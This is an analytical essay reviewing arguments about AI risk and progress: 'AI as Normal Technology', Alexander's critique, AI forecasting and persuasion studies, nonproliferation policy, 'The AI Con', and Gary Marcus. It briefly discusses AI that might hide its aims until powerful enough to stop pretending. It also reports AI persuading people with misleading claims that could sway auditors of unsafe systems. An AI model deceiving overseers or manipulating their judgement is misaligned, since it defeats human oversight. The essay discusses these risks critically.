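Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. By their definition, a risk is speculative if it might really be zero and research could establish whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed a speculative risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it a chance of about 2% of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was either zero or 100%, and the 2% reflected gaps in their measurements, which further observation filled. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because an estimate such as a 10% risk in the next decade mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation is unlikely to settle it.

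Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk from misalignment might be zero because organisations test technology before they trust it. In the best-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more. They instead imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole, they argue, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. A system might also behave well only until it had enough power to stop pretending. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, and expect AI to help detect it.

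Alexander responded with the example of Grok. After xAI instructed the chatbot to avoid political correctness in July 2025, it called itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took it offline, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. Grok wasn't making consequential decisions, so the episode doesn't quite refute the claim about testing. But the Defense Department signed its contract with xAI that summer, which suggests that a public failure does less to keep an AI from being given more consequential work than Narayanan and Kapoor assume.

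Alexander also attacked the definition. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too, with a quarter of those on the forecasting site Metaculus putting the chance of one before 2050 below 16% and another quarter putting it above 40%. Someone with perfect foresight would give both nuclear war and an AI catastrophe a probability of either zero or 100%. Alexander considers the AI risk harder to estimate, but only by degree. He argued that even a sound distinction between the two risks would be a poor guide to action. In March 2020, some commentators thought a global pandemic unlikely because the forecast depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread outside China, but those assumptions turned out to be true.

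The distinction is real, because research can reduce some kinds of uncertainty much more than others. But that is a reason to do the research urgently, not a reason to give the risk lower priority. When astronomers thought the asteroid YR4 had a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, they pointed telescopes at it. They could also count on an answer years before any impact, which nobody can promise for an AI system that might be hiding its aims. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research on risks, so the practical dispute is about what governments should do if the research hasn't produced an answer in time.

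"AI as Normal Technology" also argues for restraint on the grounds that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, since forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. It adds that a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Alexander points out that the paper doesn't demand precise models consistently. It treats AI's possible erosion of social trust as a serious concern, though nobody has a precise model of that either.

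### Two predictions about human limits

If human performance is already close to the best possible in important fields, no AI can far outperform people in them, and control becomes much easier. Narayanan and Kapoor named two such fields. They predicted that AI would be unable to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams with simple tools, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

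In Metaculus's forecasting contests, a team of the ten best AI programs competes against a team of ten professional human forecasters. A score of zero is a draw, and a negative score means the humans did better.

| Round | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
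| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The essay came out in the quarter when the professionals had their largest lead over the programs. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that the latest lead was far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program. Building a strong program doesn't require a large company, since Metaculus found that hobbyists had built seven of the top ten in the spring round.

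Another comparison is slightly more favourable to AI. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on prediction-market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events. However, the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and has since estimated how those people would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that this measures improving machines against a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same problem and planned to collect new human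 forecasts in the autumn.

Some forecasters have changed their minds about how well AI can forecast. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thought they were close. When he wrote that in August, an AI program was leading the summer's Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament that had not yet finished. By November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans on traditional questions.

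A draw is consistent with the prediction that AI wouldn't get meaningfully ahead, but it leaves almost no margin. Alexander called the prediction a "great test case" in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published that July on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. If AI levels off near the best humans, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too, but if it keeps improving at its recent rate, it should be well ahead of the best humans by mid-2027.

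The evidence on persuasion fits their argument less well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations with either an AI or a human persuader. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, ordinary people shifted opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 13. The debaters had chosen the topics, been paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after two practice sessions with the AI that had beaten them, they shifted opinion by 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

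AI seems to have won by writing more text in less time. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Narayanan and Kapoor had named speed as an important human limitation but thought it irrelevant in most fields, and persuasion by text now looks like an exception. The result also partly supports their case, because limiting the length and speed of messages is the kind of ordinary safeguard they favour.

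The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They first had a conversation with AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

This doesn't refute the prediction, because giving a few pence to a good cause is very far from acting against one's own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor set that condition more than a year before the result, so they didn't invent it to explain the result away. In April 2025 they had already discounted an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations and found that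 AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

But the prediction covers only persuading people to act against their own interests, which is too narrow to support the argument. An auditor who approves an unsafe system because of a misleading report doesn't think he is acting against his own interests. Participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. Safeguards that depend on human judgement are vulnerable to misleading claims, even if people can't be talked into harming themselves.

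### Resilience or nonproliferation

Because Narayanan and Kapoor distrust forecasts of AI risk, they want governments to prepare for many kinds of harm instead of trying to prevent one. They call this resilience. It includes protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, requiring companies to report incidents, and helping defenders adopt AI, all of which would be useful in almost any future. More cautiously, Narayanan and Kapoor would also encourage competition and the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

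Nonproliferation could take the form of licences, export controls or a ban on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it unenforceable, because the knowledge is widespread and training is getting cheaper. The policy is also brittle, because a single theft defeats it. And if most products rely on the same few models, one flaw affects them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

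They admit that the choice is a dilemma. If superintelligence is coming, open models could put it beyond anyone's control. If AI is normal technology, concentrating it in a few companies worsens the dangers they take most seriously, such as inequality and the abuse of power. A compromise between the two policies could easily fail at both. Alexander thought they had exaggerated the conflict. He expected the large companies to reach dangerous capabilities well before open models do, so he thought rules for those companies, or a treaty between countries, would reduce both dangers. He also found it odd to claim that wide distribution helps governments respond to shocks, since a state can impose sanctions on terrorists more easily through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies.

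The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised the original essay and agreed that the economic evidence mostly fits it, but he disagreed with it about risk. He argued that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this could justify extraordinary rules that stop companies from selling some products.

In their reply, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their reassurance about misuse therefore has to rest on the balance between attack and defence and on investment in resilience, rather than on slow diffusion. They argued that nuclear nonproliferation worked, at great cost, only because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and open-weight models are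 only months behind the best closed ones. To stop dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would need growing powers over what people may build and publish. They cited the American attempt to restrict encryption software, which would have held back online banking and commerce if the government had not abandoned it.

"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that resilience, its own remedy, requires legislators to allocate money and agencies to cooperate, and it describes the American federal government as poor at both. An executive order aimed at a few companies is much easier. The paper's argument is a fair defence of resilience as a goal, but the safer policy depends on a kind of government that the United States doesn't reliably have.

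### Cybersecurity as the test

Narayanan and Kapoor chose cybersecurity as their main example of successful resilience. For years, anyone could download automated tools that find software flaws far faster than people can. Defenders, who had better access to their own systems than attackers did, used these tools to make their software safer. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again for a while, and that schools, hospitals and power grids were badly prepared.

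In April 2026 Anthropic tried both policies at once. It withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its hacking ability, but gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. About two months later, in June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. This fits the claim that nonproliferation delays wide access by months at best, although a company's choice to release its own model is weak evidence about what a law could achieve.

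In their reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and called efforts like Project Glasswing important but not enough on their own. They want AI-assisted security testing to reach schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses as well as technology companies. They also want experts to be rewarded for reporting flaws in other products, not only those of technology companies.

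But finding a software flaw protects no one until someone writes a fix and users install it, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about institutions that lack the capacity to defend themselves. Defenders therefore face the same human and organisational delays that slow AI's spread through the economy, while attackers can use a new model the day they get it.

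## What do "The AI Con" and Gary Marcus argue, and have they been right?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become as important as electricity. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna think even that view is too generous to the industry. In *The AI Con*, they argue that the products companies sell as AI do much less than their makers claim, and that people should often refuse to use them. Gary Marcus takes the technology and its dangers more seriously than they do, but thinks the industry is building it the wrong way.

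### "AI" as a sales pitch

The phrase "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in a funding proposal for a summer workshop. Bender and Hanna think it is still mainly a marketing term. Companies apply it to chatbots, facial recognition, credit scoring and self-driving cars, which work and fail in different ways, so a success with one product makes the others look better. They prefer to talk about automation and ask what a system automates. They also use mocking names, such as "mathy maths" for AI and "synthetic text extruding machine" for a language model.

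They mean the second name literally. In their view, a language model has no access to what its words are about. Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a story about two people stranded on separate islands who talk through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable, and after listening for long enough it can stand in for one of them in small talk. Then the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, so it can't help. A 2021 paper that Bender co-wrote called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability. The reader supplies the meaning, so a false answer can sound as sensible as a true one.

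Bender and Hanna treat warnings of extinction as part of the same sales effort as promises of paradise. In their view, an executive who warns that his product could end the world is also telling investors how powerful it is and drawing attention away from present harms such as energy use and worse jobs. The lawyer who reviewed *The AI Con* for LLRX, an online legal-technology magazine, was mostly hostile but enjoyed their mockery of people who say AI could destroy humanity and then oppose any limits on it.

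But a warning that helps a company's sales can still be correct. Some companies have also started to make sacrifices because of the dangers they warn about. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心. The delay is short, but it would be an odd choice if the warnings were only advertising.

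### Robotaxis, screenwriters and refusal

Bender and Hanna's strongest evidence concerns work. Robotaxi companies advertise cars that drive themselves, but people in remote offices help the cars when they get stuck. The *New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Cruise staff stepped in every two and a half to five miles, and that the company had about one and a half workers for each car. Bender and Hanna conclude that automation often moves work out of sight instead of removing it. The Cruise example supports this, though a company may need fewer helpers as its cars improve.

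In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, went on strike, partly over AI. Writers feared that studios would have a chatbot produce a bad script and then pay a person a lower rate to rewrite it. After 148 days they won a contract that stops studios from making them use AI or treating AI as an author. The contract also requires studios to tell writers when material the studios give them came from AI.

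The strike fits the remedy that Bender and Hanna call "strategic refusal", which means choosing not to use AI where it does harm and organising so that the choice has some force. The screenwriters won something narrower than refusal, since a writer may still use AI if the studio agrees, but their strong union let them bargain over it. Bender and Hanna also want stronger laws on privacy and transparency. They give readers questions to ask anyone selling AI, such as how the seller evaluated the system, who benefits from it, and what recourse people have if it harms them. They also recommend ridicule, and the book grew out of a comic show, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, in which they and their friends heckled inflated claims about AI.

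The website for *The AI Con* promotes the book with praise from *Nature*, *Science*, the *Guardian* and the *New York Review of Books*. It also quotes a *New Scientist* reviewer who left open whether AI is more powerful than Bender and Hanna suggest, but found many of their arguments about harm to society correct either way. Some of those arguments are stronger if AI works well, because a studio has more reason to replace its writers when AI can write good scripts.

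LLRX complained that *The AI Con* never admits that generative AI is useful, and preferred Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier book, *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which admits this at the start. LLRX also accused Bender and Hanna of blurring older systems, such as credit scoring, with language models. That complaint is only partly fair, because the book is about the careless use of one word, "AI", for all of them. But the systems do differ, so Cruise's use of remote staff tells us little about chatbots.

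In the lawyer's best example, Bender and Hanna predict that privileged students will get AI along with attentive teachers, while most students will get AI in place of attention. They cite the "long history of ed tech" as support. They also quote a more hopeful Wharton professor without naming him or mentioning his book on the subject. LLRX identifies him as Ethan Mollick. The reviewer, who once taught in a crowded school in one of the poorest parts of West Virginia, thought AI would have helped there.

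LLRX also reports an exchange between Bender and Hanna and the podcast host Alex Kantrowitz, who told them that ChatGPT had helped him make more of a short holiday in Paris. They advised him to look at French newspapers and ask Parisians for tips instead, though he doesn't speak French. Their advice reflects a coherent view about what makes a holiday worthwhile, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT advised him badly. The book often fails to separate these two kinds of objection.

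### Objecting to "normal"

Audrey Watters, a critic of education technology, made a similar attack on Narayanan and Kapoor in a talk for a California State University series on 23 November 2026. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) asked what had changed between "snake oil" and "normal". She argued that either AI now works as advertised, which she denied, or people have grown used to the fraud. She allowed that this reading might be ungenerous, and it is, because the passage she quotes from *AI Snake Oil* already separates AI that works from AI that can't.

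Watters's objection to inevitability is harder to answer. She argued that calling a technology normal places it in a story in which science always moves forward and everyone else adapts. She drew on the historian David Noble, who studied the automation of American industry after the Second World War. He found that engineers presented themselves as servants of progress while working to meet the criteria of owners, the military and other government agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor insist that people can shape AI at many points, but most of their advice is about adopting it well, whereas Watters, like Bender and Hanna, wants people to be able to refuse it.

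### Marcus and the even numbers

Marcus's technical argument goes back to an experiment he published in 1998, which he described to Leah Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview for a computing magazine. He trained small neural networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks could return some even numbers that weren't in the training examples, but they systematically failed on odd ones, which a person who had grasped the rule "repeat the number" would have got right. Every even number in binary ends in 0, so no training example had a 1 in the last place.

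Marcus concluded that neural networks are good at filling the gaps between their examples and bad at going beyond them, a difficulty researchers call "distribution shift". A model trained on much of the internet has far more examples, so it fails less often, but he thinks it still hasn't learned the underlying rule. In August 2025 he cited an Arizona State University study in which models' step-by-step reasoning broke down outside the range of their training. He called this full vindication, which was too strong, because the study used small models trained from scratch in an artificial setting.

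Marcus argued in his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" that if the flaw lies in how networks learn, more data and computing power will make the failures rarer without eliminating them. He would combine neural networks with symbolic AI, an approach researchers call neurosymbolic. Symbolic AI is an older kind of program that applies explicit rules to symbols, as algebra does. The rule x + x = 2x, for example, holds for every number, including those nobody has tried. Marcus also wants systems to keep an explicit model of the world, with lasting records of what exists and how things are related.

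### His verdicts on AI 2027 and GPT-5

In May 2025 Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He complained that it doesn't explain how each AI system improves on the last. He also calculated that if the scenario needs eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, its probability is 0.05⁸, or about 1 in 26 billion. Marcus assumed independence for simplicity, but the tiny probability results mostly from that assumption. An AI that excelled at research would make the later developments much more likely. If each had a 50% chance once the one before it had happened, the probability would be 1 in 256.

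Marcus predicted that AI agents able to help seriously with research would probably stay in a "just a demo, still being debugged" phase for years. For programming, at least, this was wrong within months. *November Inflection* (2026), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, dates the turning point to November 2025, when new models from Anthropic and OpenAI could handle much harder coding problems. Marcus was closer to right in doubting that agents would soon be reliable researchers. Nearly a year later, OpenAI's agents still couldn't complete most of their half-day research tasks alone.

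When Kokotajlo pushed back his forecast dates in late 2025, Marcus declared in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI wasn't coming in 2027 and that American policy rested on a fantasy. The forecasters have since moved their dates closer again.

Unlike Bender and Hanna, Marcus doesn't think the danger is invented. He couldn't rule out AGI arriving within ten years, and he thought the world would be unprepared if it did. He wanted legislation and an international research effort on AI safety, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. He shared the aim of *AI 2027* but thought it was undermining that aim, because stories of imminent AGI help companies raise money and frighten governments into racing.

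GPT-5 came out that August. Before the release, Marcus published *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5*, which was his 2022 essay about GPT-4 with the 4 changed to a 5. Its forecasts, such as that the model would still make foolish errors, were so general that they were hard to get wrong. In his review, *GPT-5*, he called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". It still made mistakes about the rules of chess and the parts of objects in pictures. He granted that it wasn't a terrible model, but wrote that nobody with intellectual integrity should still believe that pure scaling would lead to AGI.

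### Did progress stall?

Some journalists interpreted Marcus's argument more broadly than he intended. Wilkins, in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We’ve Already Hit Peak AI*, reported him as saying that AI didn't seem to be getting much better. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, used Marcus's verdict to raise the question in the title. Marcus later protested on X that his 2022 essay was about what scaling could do by itself, not about AI's upper limits. That is a fair account of the argument, but the essay's title, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", was likely to cause this confusion.

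The claim that progress would stall was false. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

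The claim that scaling alone is not enough has done better. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then improve it through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. "Pretraining loss" measures how badly the model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained why this number can be misleading in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). 机器之心 reports his figures for four OpenAI models, along with their scores on Anthropic's own index of ability.

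| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3 beat it because of their reinforcement learning. Kaplan was arguing against an OpenAI proposal to set limits by pretraining loss, so he had a reason to pick examples where that measure fails. But he disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability. He adds that computing power may still be the most important resource because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

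This supports Marcus's account of the problem more than his proposed solution. Pretraining has kept improving, and the loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.279 in early 2025 to 0.237 for its best public model in late 2026. The additions were mostly reinforcement learning and better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design, where Marcus had looked for the answer, made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used a ten-millionth of 10²⁶ operations, so the split may differ for full-size models.

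Marcus thinks the industry has adopted the neurosymbolic approach he recommended without admitting it. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, published in April 2026, he gave that title to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Leaked source code had revealed a 3,167-line component full of if-then rules, with 486 branch points. He took this as proof that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. The leak shows that Anthropic wrapped its model in a lot of conventional code, but not how much that code contributes. *November Inflection* gives most of the credit to a new model, working together with Claude Code. And if any language model that runs inside an ordinary program counts as neurosymbolic, nearly every AI product does. In 2025 Marcus had asked for new architectures with explicit knowledge "at their very core", which is a much stronger demand.

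His record on financial predictions is also mixed. He has warned since 2023 that competition would drive down prices and prevent profits. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (13 November 2026), he pointed to six-month falls of 29% in Nvidia's share price and 54% in that of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. He admitted that high valuations had lasted far longer than he expected. The falls coincided with a leadership crisis at Nvidia, so it's too early to call them the end of a bubble.

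### The parrots and the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had worked on the proof with Claude for months. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The communities behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Torres also lists a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis".

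It followed a year of such results. In March, Willison (2026) quoted Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, who wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI after Claude solved a problem he had spent weeks on. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Hundreds more results followed in October.

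Bender and Hanna can still say that Claude doesn't understand prime numbers, since Lean checks the steps whether or not anything understood them. But they also meant their argument to show what people should expect from such a system. The octopus in the thought experiment is useless as soon as something new comes up, whereas Claude has helped answer a question that no text had answered before.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must give people insight, so this one doesn't count. Their objection is about what mathematicians want from a proof, and it gives no reason to doubt the result. The proof may also become easier to study. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

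In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI. He wrote that a brilliant mathematician had guided the work, and that both the mathematician and Claude had relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines that people had built by hand. Few other fields have anything like it. Marcus had similarly argued in May 2025 that training on synthetic data works for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, but not for questions such as how a war would go.

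Some of his other points are weaker. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, so expert guidance isn't always necessary. He gave the proof's length in ordinary prose as 250,000 pages, a figure Alpöge admitted the next day was a joke. The real figure is 60,000, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Marcus also compared the result to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which changed little outside chess. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software.

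The proof is hard to reconcile with the lesson Marcus drew from the even numbers. He could reply that each step lay close to mathematics Claude had already seen. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta Magazine* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. But if so, filling the gaps between known examples was enough to solve a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve since 1859. Marcus offers no way to measure how far a problem lies from a model's training data before the model attempts it, so his rule can't be used to predict failures, only to explain them afterwards.
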